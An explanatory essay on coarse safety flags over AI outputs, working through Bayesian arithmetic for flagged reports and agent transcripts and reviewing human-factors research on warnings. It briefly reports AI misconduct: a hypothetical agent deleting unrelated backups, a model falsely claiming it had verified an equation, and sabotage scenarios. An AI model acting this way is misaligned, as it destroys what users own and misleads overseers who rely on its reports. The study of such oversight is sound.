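# Coarse safety flags and human judgment of AI outputs

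## What a coarse flag is and who has to act on it

A safety flag is a warning that a person or program attaches to all or part of an AI system's output. Developers, testers and users depend on flags because AI systems now write more text and take more actions than anyone can review in full. Flags differ in how precisely they locate a fault, from an entire working session to a single phrase. This matters to whoever has to act on the output, because a correct warning can still leave them with most of the checking to do.

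Suppose an AI system writes a research report on a new blood-pressure drug. Of the report's 20 factual claims, 19 are right. The fourteenth is wrong, giving the main trial's enrollment as 4,100 patients instead of 1,400. An automated tool checks the report, and the editor who must approve it sees a banner at the top: "this output contains inaccurate content".

The banner is true, but the editor cannot tell from it which claim is wrong or how many are. The editor cannot judge how serious the problem is either, because a misspelt name and an invented trial would have produced the same banner. The editor also does not know whether the checker examined all 20 claims or stopped at the first one that failed. Every claim in the report is now somewhat more suspect, and how much more depends on how many faults such reports usually contain.

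A flag's unit is the stretch of material it applies to, such as a whole transcript, a whole answer, a step, a claim or a phrase. A flag is coarse when its unit is much larger than the fault that caused it. The editor's banner is coarse because it covers the full report and the fault is one number. A located flag points to the step, claim or phrase at fault. A mark beside claim 14 would be located, and a mark on the figure "4,100" would be even more precise. Coarseness depends on both the flag and the fault. If the system had written about the wrong drug altogether, a banner over the whole report would fit the fault exactly.

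Coarse flags are used in practice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, includes the instructions for an AI reviewer that compares each note with the conversation between doctor and patient. The reviewer must consider everything worded differently in the note and look for faults such as an invented dose or a symptom recorded as present when the patient denied it. Its answer for the whole note is YES if any item fails and NO otherwise. The instructions require the reviewer to check each item, but the answer doesn't show which one failed, so a flag may be coarse even when the detection behind it was precise.

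*PremiseCheck* (2026), by contrast, checks comments in peer reviews of scientific papers and gives, with each flag, the premise that the checking model finds false. One flagged comment rested on the premise that a paper had no summary of its takeaways, but the paper's authors had replied that every experiment section ended with one. Anyone who receives that flag can check the premise by reading the ends of the experiment sections.

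A mixed form lies between these two. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a program that reads every message in a transcript and returns "true" or "false" for whether the AI refused its task. The sample output also includes a one-line explanation that mentions a refusal at the third message and a change of course at the seventh. The flag is coarse if the reviewer's screen shows only the true-or-false column, but displaying the explanation as well restores most of the information about where to look. Another program in the same paper lists the exact messages in which an agent tried a command that did not exist.

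### Coarse flags and wrong flags

A flag is correct if its unit contains at least one fault of the kind named. A false alarm is a flag on a unit with no such fault, and a miss is a faulty unit with no flag. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" come from signal detection theory, a framework for scoring any detector, human or mechanical, against what was really there. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) sets out the theory's four outcomes for an automatic alarm: a hit (alarm and real failure), a miss, a false alarm, and a correct rejection (no alarm and no failure).

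By this scoring the editor's banner is a hit. It would be a false alarm only if all 20 claims were right.

If the checker marks claim 3 instead of claim 14, it has made a false alarm on claim 3 and a miss on claim 14. Yet the same result counts as correct when reduced to a yes or no for the whole report, because the report does contain a fault. A monitor could score perfectly on whole reports and point to the wrong sentence every time. Accuracy on whole outputs is therefore little evidence of accuracy on individual claims, and a designer who moves from flagging outputs to flagging claims has to measure accuracy again.

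The words "at least one" and "of the kind named" in the definition also limit what a reviewer can infer from a correct flag. A report correctly flagged as inaccurate may contain more than one inaccuracy, and it may also be dangerous or one-sided.

A flag can include extra detail and still be coarse. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for defects in the standard tests that developers use to measure AI agents. Their rubrics grade a transcript from 0 to 3, where 1 means ambiguous evidence of a defect, 2 means a clear defect with no apparent effect on the test's validity, and 3 means a clear defect that changes whether tasks pass or fail. A reviewer who sees only a 3 knows that the problem is serious but still has to search the whole transcript for it.

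### Where flags come from

Many flags come from monitors, which are models or programs that read AI outputs and score or flag them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool that runs such programs, called scanners, over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Some scanners look for refusals, others for signs that a model is aware of being tested. The builder of a scanner must first choose what to analyze, such as the user's messages, the model's reasoning or its tool use, and should later compare a sample of the results with human judgment. This automation is needed because there is too much material to read by hand. Mohl and colleagues note that a test run can take between 100 million and a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for one task.

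The second source is classifiers, which sort content into categories such as medical advice or instructions for a weapon. The operator sets a score above which the product labels an answer or withholds it. Readers can decide for themselves what to do with a labeled answer, but if the product withholds the answer, nobody sees any of it, including the parts that were sound.

People also raise very coarse flags, as when a user presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply or a contractor marks a long transcript "unsafe" and passes it to a colleague. Human flags are often coarse because writing down where the fault lies takes time, and the form may have no box for it.

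The reviewer is the person who decides what to do with an output after seeing its flag or lack of one. This may be an editor, a safety analyst or a clinician, but often it is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that AI agents ask their users for approval during a task, so the same person is both trying to get a job done and overseeing the system that does it.

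### A long transcript with one harmful step

Agents pose a harder version of the editor's problem. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its operation as a loop in which the agent plans, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software may add checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. The transcript is the full record of the system's messages, reasoning and actions in one session.

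Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent takes 100 steps. Nearly all of them are ordinary, such as opening files, rewriting a function and running the tests. At step 63 the disk is full, and the agent deletes a folder of database backups that has nothing to do with the job. The tests pass at step 100. A monitor then correctly flags the session with the words "this transcript contains a harmful action".

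An engineer who opens this transcript has a harder job than the editor. The editor can check most of the 20 claims in any order, but the engineer may mistake step 63 for routine tidying unless an earlier step has shown what the folder contained. Steps 64 to 100 used the space that the deletion freed, yet the repaired function may still work well. The harm has also already happened, and editing the log won't restore the backups, whereas the editor can fix the report by correcting a number. A hundred steps is a modest length for a transcript, and Mitchell and colleagues describe agent records as dense, rapidly generated and spread over components that can change or disappear.

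### What the reviewer can do with a flag

The reviewer can accept the output despite the flag, discard it, repair it, escalate it to someone with more time or authority, or turn the flag into feedback for training the system. These decisions need different amounts of information, and a coarse flag is much more useful for some than for others.

Discarding an output requires the least detail from a flag. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Its AI judge searches agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and, as Mohl and colleagues report, marks the samples it catches for review and disqualification. If any use of a forbidden source invalidates an attempt, one confirmed breach is enough to discard it, and only the person confirming the breach needs to know where it is in the log. The blood-pressure report is different because its other 19 claims are still useful.

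A reviewer has to locate a fault before fixing it, either from the flag or by searching. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a system for AI-made product advertisements in which AI judges flag individual scenes and captions, and people then accept or reject each finding and edit the video. If the judges flagged only the advertisement as a whole, the editors would have to watch all of it, checking for every possible fault.

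Escalating a coarse flag gives someone else the job of finding what prompted it. That can be sensible when the second person knows more, as a database administrator would about the deleted backups, but it doesn't make the flag more precise. It helps if everyone who handles the flag understands its purpose. The instructions for labelling transcripts in *EJAI* (2026), a project on data centres and environmental justice, call for a flag only on the labels that an ambiguity affects. They describe flags as a way to prioritise human checking, "not as a confidence score", so a reader who took such a flag as a verdict would be misusing it.

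Training feedback has the widest effect because it can change later outputs. If a developer turns the editor's banner into a penalty on the whole report, 19 correct claims are penalized along with the wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop in which people's responses during oversight become training material, so careless oversight can shape the next version of the system.

### How judgment goes wrong

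Reviewers can make four errors, and a flag that is correct in every case protects them from none of the four.

One mistake is discarding sound content. The editor who rejects the whole report, or deletes a page to be safe, loses accurate claims that were perhaps hard to find. The engineer who reverts all 100 steps loses a working repair and still has no backups.

Another is stopping after the first fault. The editor notices a carelessly rounded percentage at claim 3, assumes it triggered the banner, corrects it and approves the rest. The report goes out with the wrong trial size at claim 14, and nothing on the page shows the editor that the warning hasn't been resolved.

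Flags can lead people to trust unflagged content too much. The next report in the queue has no banner, so the editor passes it after a glance, even though the checker may have missed a fault or may never have looked for faults of that kind. The same thing can happen within a single output of 20 claims, when a flag on claim 14 makes the other 19 look approved.

The last is ignoring flags. After weeks of banners that led to long searches and trivial corrections, the editor dismisses the next one. A correct flag looks like a false alarm to an editor who never finds the fault, so editors may start ignoring coarse flags sooner than the flags' accuracy would suggest.

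Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described much of this behaviour in settings such as cockpits and hospital wards before there were language models to monitor. Four of their terms are useful for discussing AI flags.

**Compliance** is acting on a warning when one appears. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) treats compliance and reliance as two distinct responses to a warning system. A pilot knows how to comply with a cockpit light that signals ice in the carburettor, but someone who sees a banner over a report of 20 claims could comply by throwing the report away or by spending an afternoon checking it.

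**Reliance** is treating the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, under Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often an alarm is correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. A reviewer may therefore have good reason to act on every flag a monitor raises but no reason to assume that unflagged outputs are safe.

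**Automation bias** is giving a machine's advice, or its silence, more weight than the evidence supports. The term took shape in aviation research. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the idea to AI and warns that the bias can weaken a user's ability to control a system.

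**Alarm fatigue** is declining attention to warnings after many that needed no action. It is a hospital term. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 device alarms per intensive-care patient per day. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition and proposed a working one based on desensitisation and slower response. They list both false alarms and an excess of true ones among the causes, so a monitor that is never wrong could still exhaust the people who read its flags.

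## What a correct flag tells the reviewer about each part

The editor who sees a correct banner over 20 claims knows that at least one of them is wrong. How much this should lower the editor's trust in any single claim depends on how often such claims are wrong in general and on whether errors tend to occur together in the same report.

Suppose first that each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. This figure is illustrative, like the other assumed rates and costs below, but plausible. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, were incorrect, in answers with about seven correct claims each.

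### One claim in a flagged report

Each claim is right with probability 0.95, so all 20 are right with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The other 64% of reports contain at least one wrong claim. A monitor that always judged whole reports correctly would flag exactly those reports.

A single claim, say the seventh, is wrong in 5% of all reports. Every one of those reports gets a flag, because one wrong claim is enough to trigger it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, claim 7 is therefore wrong in 0.05/0.64, or 7.8%, of flagged reports. The flag raises the probability that the report contains a fault from 64% to 100%, but it raises the probability that claim 7 is wrong only from 5% to 7.8%.

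A flagged report contains on average about 1.6 wrong claims (20 × 0.078), so an editor who discards it also loses about 18.4 sound ones.

If an output has n parts, each independently faulty with probability p, a correct flag on the output raises the chance that a given part is faulty from p to p / (1 − (1 − p)^n). When faults are rare, this is close to 1/n, because a flagged output nearly always contains exactly one. For example, if each of an agent's 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 9.5% of runs contain a harmful step. A correct flag raises the chance for each step from 0.1% to about 1%, so on average about 99 of the 100 steps in a flagged run are harmless.

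The chances shift as the editor works through the report. If the first ten claims turn out to be right, at least one of the other ten must be wrong, and each now has a 12.5% chance of being wrong. Finding a wrong claim lowers the chances for the rest. If the editor checks in order and claim 3 is the first to fail, that error is enough to explain the banner, so claims 4 to 20 go back to 5% each, as if nobody had flagged the report. An editor who corrects claim 3 and approves the remaining 17 without checking them therefore has a 58% chance of letting at least one more wrong claim through.

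A graded score for the whole answer has a similar weakness. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring a model's uncertainty phrase by phrase, uses the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the date should be 1903. The whole sentence gets an uncertainty score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scored separately, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81, so the single score is far too high for the first two phrases and too low for the third.

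### Accepting or discarding

Whether 7.8% is too much depends on the stakes. Let a sound claim be worth v to the editor, let an accepted wrong claim cost c, and let a discarded claim count for nothing either way. If q is the chance that a claim is wrong, accepting it brings (1 − q)v − qc on average. Accepting therefore beats discarding as long as

c/v < (1 − q)/q.

With no flag and no monitor, q is 5% and the limit is 19, so the editor should accept the claims unless a wrong claim does more than 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A correct flag lowers the limit to 11.8. Whether or not the flag appears, the editor should accept the claims if the ratio of harm to good is 10 and discard them if it is 30. The flag alone changes the choice only when the ratio is between 11.8 and 19. Doctors apply the same standard to diagnostic tests, which are useful only if the result is likely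 to influence how they manage the patient, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

The rule is an old one in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer asked in the 1970s how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Discarding a claim corresponds to treating a patient, so B becomes c and H becomes v. With c/v at 15, the threshold is 6.25%, which falls between 5% and 7.8%, so the flag changes the decision. The payoffs match those in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, where a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, and a wrong answer is worse than abstaining.

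The hard part is estimating v and c. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to do this for tuberculosis. Calculation from expected outcomes gave a treatment threshold of 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. The threshold also varied with the stakes. In hypothetical cases of HIV patients with possible tuberculosis, clinicians' choices implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable inpatient and 79.6% for a stable one. An organisation that lets each reviewer weigh a flag by intuition should expect a similar spread.

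The rule also assumes that each claim is useful by itself. That is roughly true of a background report, but if all 20 claims support one dosage recommendation, a single error may make the recommendation worthless. The relevant probability is then the one for the whole report, and a correct flag is enough reason not to use the recommendation until the error is fixed.

### When checking pays

So far the editor could only accept or discard a claim. Suppose the editor can also check it, which takes effort valued at k and always gives the right answer, and then keeps only sound claims. Checking is then worth (1 − q)v − k per claim. It beats accepting when k is less than qc, the expected damage from accepting the claim, and it beats discarding when k is less than (1 − q)v, the expected value lost by discarding it.

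If the harm from a wrong claim, c, is ten times the value of a sound one, v, the editor should never discard a report because of the flag alone. Without a flag, checking a claim is worthwhile if the effort is less than half of v. With a correct flag, that limit rises to 78% of v. Between those limits, a correct flag should lead the editor to check claims they would otherwise accept, which is probably the most useful thing a coarse flag can do. Discarding a flagged report is the best choice only when c is more than 11.8 times v and the effort of checking a claim is more than 92% of v. Looking up a trial's enrollment takes far less effort than that. Checking is even more worthwhile if the editor can correct a wrong claim as well as delete it.

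Real checks make mistakes. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with imperfect tests by adding two more thresholds: below the lower one the doctor should leave the patient alone, above the upper one the doctor should treat at once, and only in between is the test worth doing. Translated to claims, with s for the share of wrong claims that a check catches and f for the share of sound claims that it wrongly rejects, the limits are

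lower: fv / (fv + sc)  
upper: (1 − f)v / ((1 − f)v + (1 − s)c).

If a check catches 90% of wrong claims and rejects 5% of sound ones, and c is 15 times v, the limits are 0.4% and 39%. Both 5% and 7.8% lie well inside this range, so a free check would be worth making with or without a flag. A cost narrows the range, and de Rooij and colleagues note that a costly or harmful test is hardest to justify when the probability only just exceeds the lower limit.

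The 90% may be too high if the checker is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. So a second model may well accept a claim that the first one got wrong.

### A report with no flag

If the monitor were perfect, unflagged reports would be free of the faults it checks for. If it instead catches 80% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, some unflagged reports will be faulty. Of 1,000 reports, about 642 are faulty and 358 are clean. The monitor leaves 128 faulty reports and 341 clean ones unflagged, so 27% of unflagged reports are faulty.

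The individual claims in unflagged reports look much better. The 1,000 reports contain 20,000 claims, of which about 1,000, or 5%, are wrong. If the monitor misses a fifth of faulty reports regardless of how many faults they have, the 469 unflagged reports contain 200 wrong claims. That is 2.1% of their roughly 9,400 claims, which raises the limit on c/v from 19 to about 46. In flagged reports, 7.5% of claims are wrong, so a flag raises the chance that a given claim is wrong by only half, while the absence of a flag cuts it by more than half.

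A real monitor probably catches reports with many faults more easily. The reports it misses would then have fewer faults each, and the 2.1% could fall as low as 1.4%, its value if every missed report had just one wrong claim. The 27% would stay the same.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studies warnings on news headlines and begins with a Bayesian model of a reader. The reader has a prior belief that a headline is true, an estimate of the chance that fact-checkers looked at it, and an estimate of how often fact-checkers err. If fact-checkers do better than guessing, a warning always lowers the reader's belief and the absence of one always raises it. The reader's estimate of coverage affects the size of the change. If the monitor in the example reads only half of the reports, an unflagged report is faulty 52% of the time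 and each claim in it is wrong 4.1% of the time, hardly better than with no monitor. The absence of a flag gives the reviewer no information about kinds of fault that the monitor never looks for.

Pennycook and colleagues also modeled what happens when fact-checkers mark the headlines they have verified. An unmarked headline must then be unchecked, and the rise in belief disappears in the model.

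### When faults share a cause

An editor who doesn't have time to check all 20 claims might check five and judge the rest by the result. Factories have long done this with batches of goods, a practice called acceptance sampling. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a middle ground between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. It gives the example of wartime bullets: an army can't test every bullet because testing uses them up.

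Testing a sample gives an inspector almost no information about the untested items if faults are independent. *Statistical Quality Control* works through a plan for lots of 50 pieces, of which 4% are defective purely by chance. The inspector tests five pieces and rejects the lot if any of them fails. The plan rejects 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted lots are still 3.6% defective. That small gain comes entirely from the five tested pieces, which are known to be good, while the other 45 are as likely to be defective as before. The untested pieces in rejected lots are only slightly more likely to be defective than the pieces in accepted lots.

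Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, argues that inspection protects factories against outliers, which are lots produced after the process has gone out of control and before anyone notices. In the main model Hald analyses, the producer should accept every lot without inspecting it if there are no outliers. When outliers can occur, a defective piece is evidence about the process that made it, and so about all the other pieces.

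AI reports can have outliers too. Suppose 10% of reports come from a compromised process, perhaps a corrupted database, in which each claim has a 32% chance of being wrong. In the other 90%, each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), so a designer who measured only that average couldn't tell this system from the earlier one.

| | Independent faults | Some reports compromised |
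|---|---|---|
| Average chance that a claim is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Reports with at least one wrong claim | 64% | 40% |
| Chance for each claim after a correct flag | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Highest c/v at which to accept a flagged claim | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Chance for any other claim after a randomly picked one proves wrong | 5% | 21% |
| Highest c/v at which to accept that other claim | 19 | 3.7 |

The 21% comes from a two-step calculation. Of every 50 wrong claims, 32 come from compromised reports and 18 from ordinary ones, so if a randomly picked claim is wrong, there is a 64% chance that its report is compromised. The probability that any other claim in that report is wrong is then 0.64 × 32% + 0.36 × 2%, or 21%. If a second claim picked at random from the report is also wrong, the chance that the report is compromised rises to 97%.

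Correct claims are also evidence. An editor who checks claims in order and finds the first 13 right and the fourteenth wrong has good reason to think the process is healthy, because a compromised process would almost certainly have produced an error sooner. Each of the last six claims then has only about a 2.5% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who records only that "a fault was found" loses this information.

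In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 language models queries that each combined five related factual questions, and found that errors tended to cluster. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next question fell from 45% to 24%, and after four right answers in a row it rose from 30% to 57%. The models were small and got half or more of the questions wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, so some runs of wrong answers may reflect hard topics more than one error leading to the next. In either case, an editor who finds several errors in a row has reason to doubt the next claim.

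Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from the first question to the fifth. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in errors towards the end of answers, so reviewers have no general reason to start searching a flagged report from the end.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes one way errors can cluster. A model misreads a constraint early on, and everything that depends on it fails. The paper, which did not measure the correlation, adds that clustering can make a fully correct output less likely than the formula for independent errors implies. This is true only if the cascade also raises the average error rate. If the average stays at 5%, clustering makes fully correct reports more common, at 60% rather than 36% in the example.

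Errors also recur by type. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that two error types made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a code-writing test. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a simple filter for three nonexistent operators matched 35% of a small model's errors in a compiler language. These patterns hold across many outputs and don't prove that a report with one error is more likely to have another. They do help with the search, since an editor who has found one invented citation knows to look for others.

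Hald concludes that choosing the correct model matters more than knowing its parameters precisely. The same seems true here. For an editor who knows one claim is wrong, whether the faults share a cause matters much more than whether the average error rate is 4% or 6%.

### Slips, contaminated sources and deception

The wrong trial size in claim 14 of the blood-pressure report looks like a slip. Swapped digits there are no reason to doubt the side effects the report lists for the drug, and throwing out the other 19 claims would be wasteful.

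If the system copied the figure faithfully from an unreliable web page, the editor should distrust every claim that came from that page, including those in other reports that carry no banner, and can leave the rest alone. The page may have supplied three claims in this report and 30 in others without a banner.

Deception is different because it undermines the evidence a reviewer would use to limit the damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had simply been assigning the expected answer. OpenAI reports that such behaviour is rare in absolute terms. But a reviewer of that draft could no longer save time by relying on the model's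 account of its own work, and would have to check the scripts behind its other claims of verification.

With sabotage, the number of faults is also a poor guide to the danger. One well-chosen falsehood among 19 true claims would do more harm and attract less attention than getting 32% of claims wrong, so a long run of sound claims is much less reassuring than it was with the corrupted database.

It can then be right to distrust all of an agent's work even when sabotage is unlikely. In the example of the agent that deleted the backups at step 63, suppose the harm from keeping a saboteur's work would be 1,000 times the value of the repaired function. By the same threshold formula, the engineer should discard all 100 steps if the chance of sabotage is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, unless a check can determine whether there was sabotage with a smaller loss than discarding the work.

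If reviewers assumed stakes this high for every fault, they could justify discarding almost anything. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English judges presumed that a witness who had lied about one matter was unreliable on all others, but many common-law jurisdictions now refuse to apply that rule automatically. Similarly, the engineer needs to know why the agent deleted the folder before distrusting the other 99 steps. If the agent's reasoning just before step 63 shows that it mistook the backups for temporary files, those steps are about as trustworthy as they were before the flag.

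## Reviewing flagged output without discarding what is sound

With the rates assumed above, a correct banner should raise the editor's estimate that any one claim is wrong from 5% to 7.8%. People rarely respond to warnings so precisely. They may doubt sound claims too much, stop searching once they find a fault, or decide that the warning is mistaken. The evidence on these reactions comes mostly from studies of people rating news headlines, radiologists searching images, and volunteers guessing whether strangers had lied. The headline studies are only indirect evidence about professional reviewers of AI output, who usually know the subject, can look things up, and are accountable for what they approve.

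### Doubt that spreads to sound content

Spillover occurs when a warning about some content makes other, sound content less credible. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, tested for it by comparing a general warning with warnings on specific headlines. They recruited 2,994 Americans online in May 2017 and showed most of them nine political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, three true and six false. Some participants first read a general message about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. Some saw a tag, either "Disputed" or "Rated false", under four of the six false headlines. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

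The general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true ones by 0.12. The tags worked better. A "Disputed" tag lowered ratings of the headlines it was attached to by 0.24 points, and a "Rated false" tag lowered them by 0.34. Neither tag had a detectable effect on ratings of true headlines.

In the regression results, people who saw both kinds of warning rated true headlines about as highly as people who saw neither, so the tags seem to have cancelled the spillover from the general warning. Perhaps people who can see which items are flagged feel less need to suspect the others. This is a single result, but it suggests that marking individual claims could limit the damage done by a banner above them.

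*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023) reports a similar contrast. In the experiment, 1,305 Americans read introductory material and then rated the credibility of four accurate headlines from 0 to 100. Those who had read that misinformation was everywhere gave lower ratings than those who had read about the restoration of a painting, but those who had read a false article followed by a fact-check of it did not.

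Fact-checks sometimes lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. In experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, researchers tested two styles of fact-check, along with media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. One style lowered Americans' belief in true claims by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale, and in false claims by 0.35. In Poland, the other style reduced belief in true claims. Neither had a significant effect in Hong Kong, and the American effects had disappeared a week later. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, an experiment with 1,105 Americans, varied how specific a warning was and found spillover onto true claims only under some conditions.

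Clayton and colleagues suggest that spillover may be a form of the "tainted truth" effect, a term from eyewitness research. Witnesses warned that they may have received misinformation sometimes overcorrect and identify fewer true details than witnesses who receive no warning.

An experiment on this effect in political news was closer to the editor's situation. After watching a video of speeches in Congress, 434 American adults read an article about them. Some then saw a warning that part of the article was inaccurate, with no indication of which part. For one group the warning was correct, because the researchers had falsified 11 of the 20 details they later asked about. This warning reduced the share of questions on which people chose the false detail from 33% to 25%. Correct answers about the nine true details fell by about four percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in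 a sample of that size. When the whole article was accurate, so the warning was false, correct answers about the same nine details fell by eight points.

These effects are mostly small. A drop of 0.12 on a four-point scale would make an editor delete a sound claim only if the editor was already close to deleting it. Some loss of trust is also justified, and the experiments measured how far belief fell but didn't establish how far it should have fallen. The results give little reason to expect reviewers to throw out whole reports because of a banner. They suggest that a vague warning makes people doubt true and false material alike, so it doesn't help reviewers tell them apart.

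### Stopping after the first fault

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that finding one abnormality in an image made them more likely to miss another. They supposed that radiologists felt satisfied after finding something and stopped looking, and the error became known as "satisfaction of search".

The error is real, but researchers have disputed the explanation that radiologists stop searching early. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of the research, about 30 years passed before anyone tested that explanation. Berbaum and colleagues then found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Based on that work, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the explanation incorrect.

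Later results were less clear. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the others. Total time barely changed, so measuring only that would have missed the shorter search of the other slices. In another study, readers had at most 30 seconds per case and spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities than on X-rays with one.

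Hollingworth and colleagues then ran their own experiment, using faint faces hidden in pictures of forests as a stand-in for abnormalities in dense tissue. Each picture contained an easy face, a hard face, both or neither, and participants had an average of 30 seconds per picture. Sixty people with no medical training found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those that appeared with an easy face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 50.0% of those that appeared with an easy face.

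Early stopping seems to explain part of the difference. When the lay participants missed a hard face, they searched for 12.8 seconds on average if they had found the easy face and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. People who generally kept searching longer after a first find also lost less accuracy on the second face. This correlation doesn't prove that making people search longer would solve the problem.

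The effect is also easy to overestimate. Researchers often count only the pictures in which people found the easy target first. This excludes pictures in which someone happened to notice the hard target early, so hard targets seem harder to find than they are. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this bias and looked at the pictures in which lay participants found the easy face first. If finding it had done no harm, the participants should have found 55.4% of the hard faces in those pictures, but they found 46.2%.

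The rest may occur because dealing with the first abnormality uses up attention, or because it leads the reader to look for more of the same. The second possibility complicates the earlier advice to look for errors of a type already found, because an editor looking for more invented citations may overlook a wrong dose. The editor should therefore go through the report again to look for other kinds of error.

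*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram also showed an abnormality in the left breast, which nobody noticed until a later CT scan revealed a second cancer. The review advises radiologists to do a structured survey before concentrating on the main finding. Reviewers of flagged reports probably need to do the same.

### Rejecting the warning

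Reviewers may also reject a correct flag. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed the responses of 373 people who each read ten short accounts of experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Half of the accounts were deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers made the detector right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and told participants which accuracy rate applied to them.

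Participants' answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the detector's when its verdict was "lie", but only 5.3 points closer to "lie" when its verdict was "true". The gap after a "lie" verdict was larger for the weaker detector (21.8 points versus 17.0) and grew with the detector's confidence in that verdict.

Part of that growth is arithmetic, since someone who ignored the detector and left every answer at zero would be about 5 points away from a hesitant accusation and 45 points away from a very confident one. But that person would be just as far from verdicts of "true", whereas the real participants stayed closer to those. The detector's accusations averaged about −25, and the average response to them was about −6, barely on the side of "lie". Its "true" verdicts averaged about +25, and the average response was about +20. Confident accusations may have put people off,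 or people may equally have kept to their own, fairly trusting opinion, which a confident accusation contradicts more sharply than a hesitant one.

Loconte and colleagues measured how well two detectors, and the people who saw their verdicts, distinguished true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better detector scored 0.90 alone, while people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76, so they would have done better to copy it. People with the weaker detector scored 0.57, not significantly different from its own 0.54.

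The participants earned nothing extra for being right, and nobody told them what would happen to a person they called a liar. One finer result, that confidence mattered differently for the two detectors, disappeared when the researchers included 120 people they had originally excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks. The finding that participants resisted accusations more than verdicts of "true" is much more secure.

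### Why people over-apply some warnings and ignore others

The headline and lie-detector experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but a plausible one is how serious it is to act on the warning. Readers lose nothing by doubting a headline, whereas calling someone a liar is a serious step, and Loconte and colleagues point out that people generally assume honesty unless they have a strong reason not to. A machine's verdict without an explanation may not be a strong enough reason. This reluctance should be weak in an editor, who can correct a trial's enrollment without accusing anyone. It could be stronger in an engineer who would have to tell a colleague that the colleague's agent had sabotaged a project.

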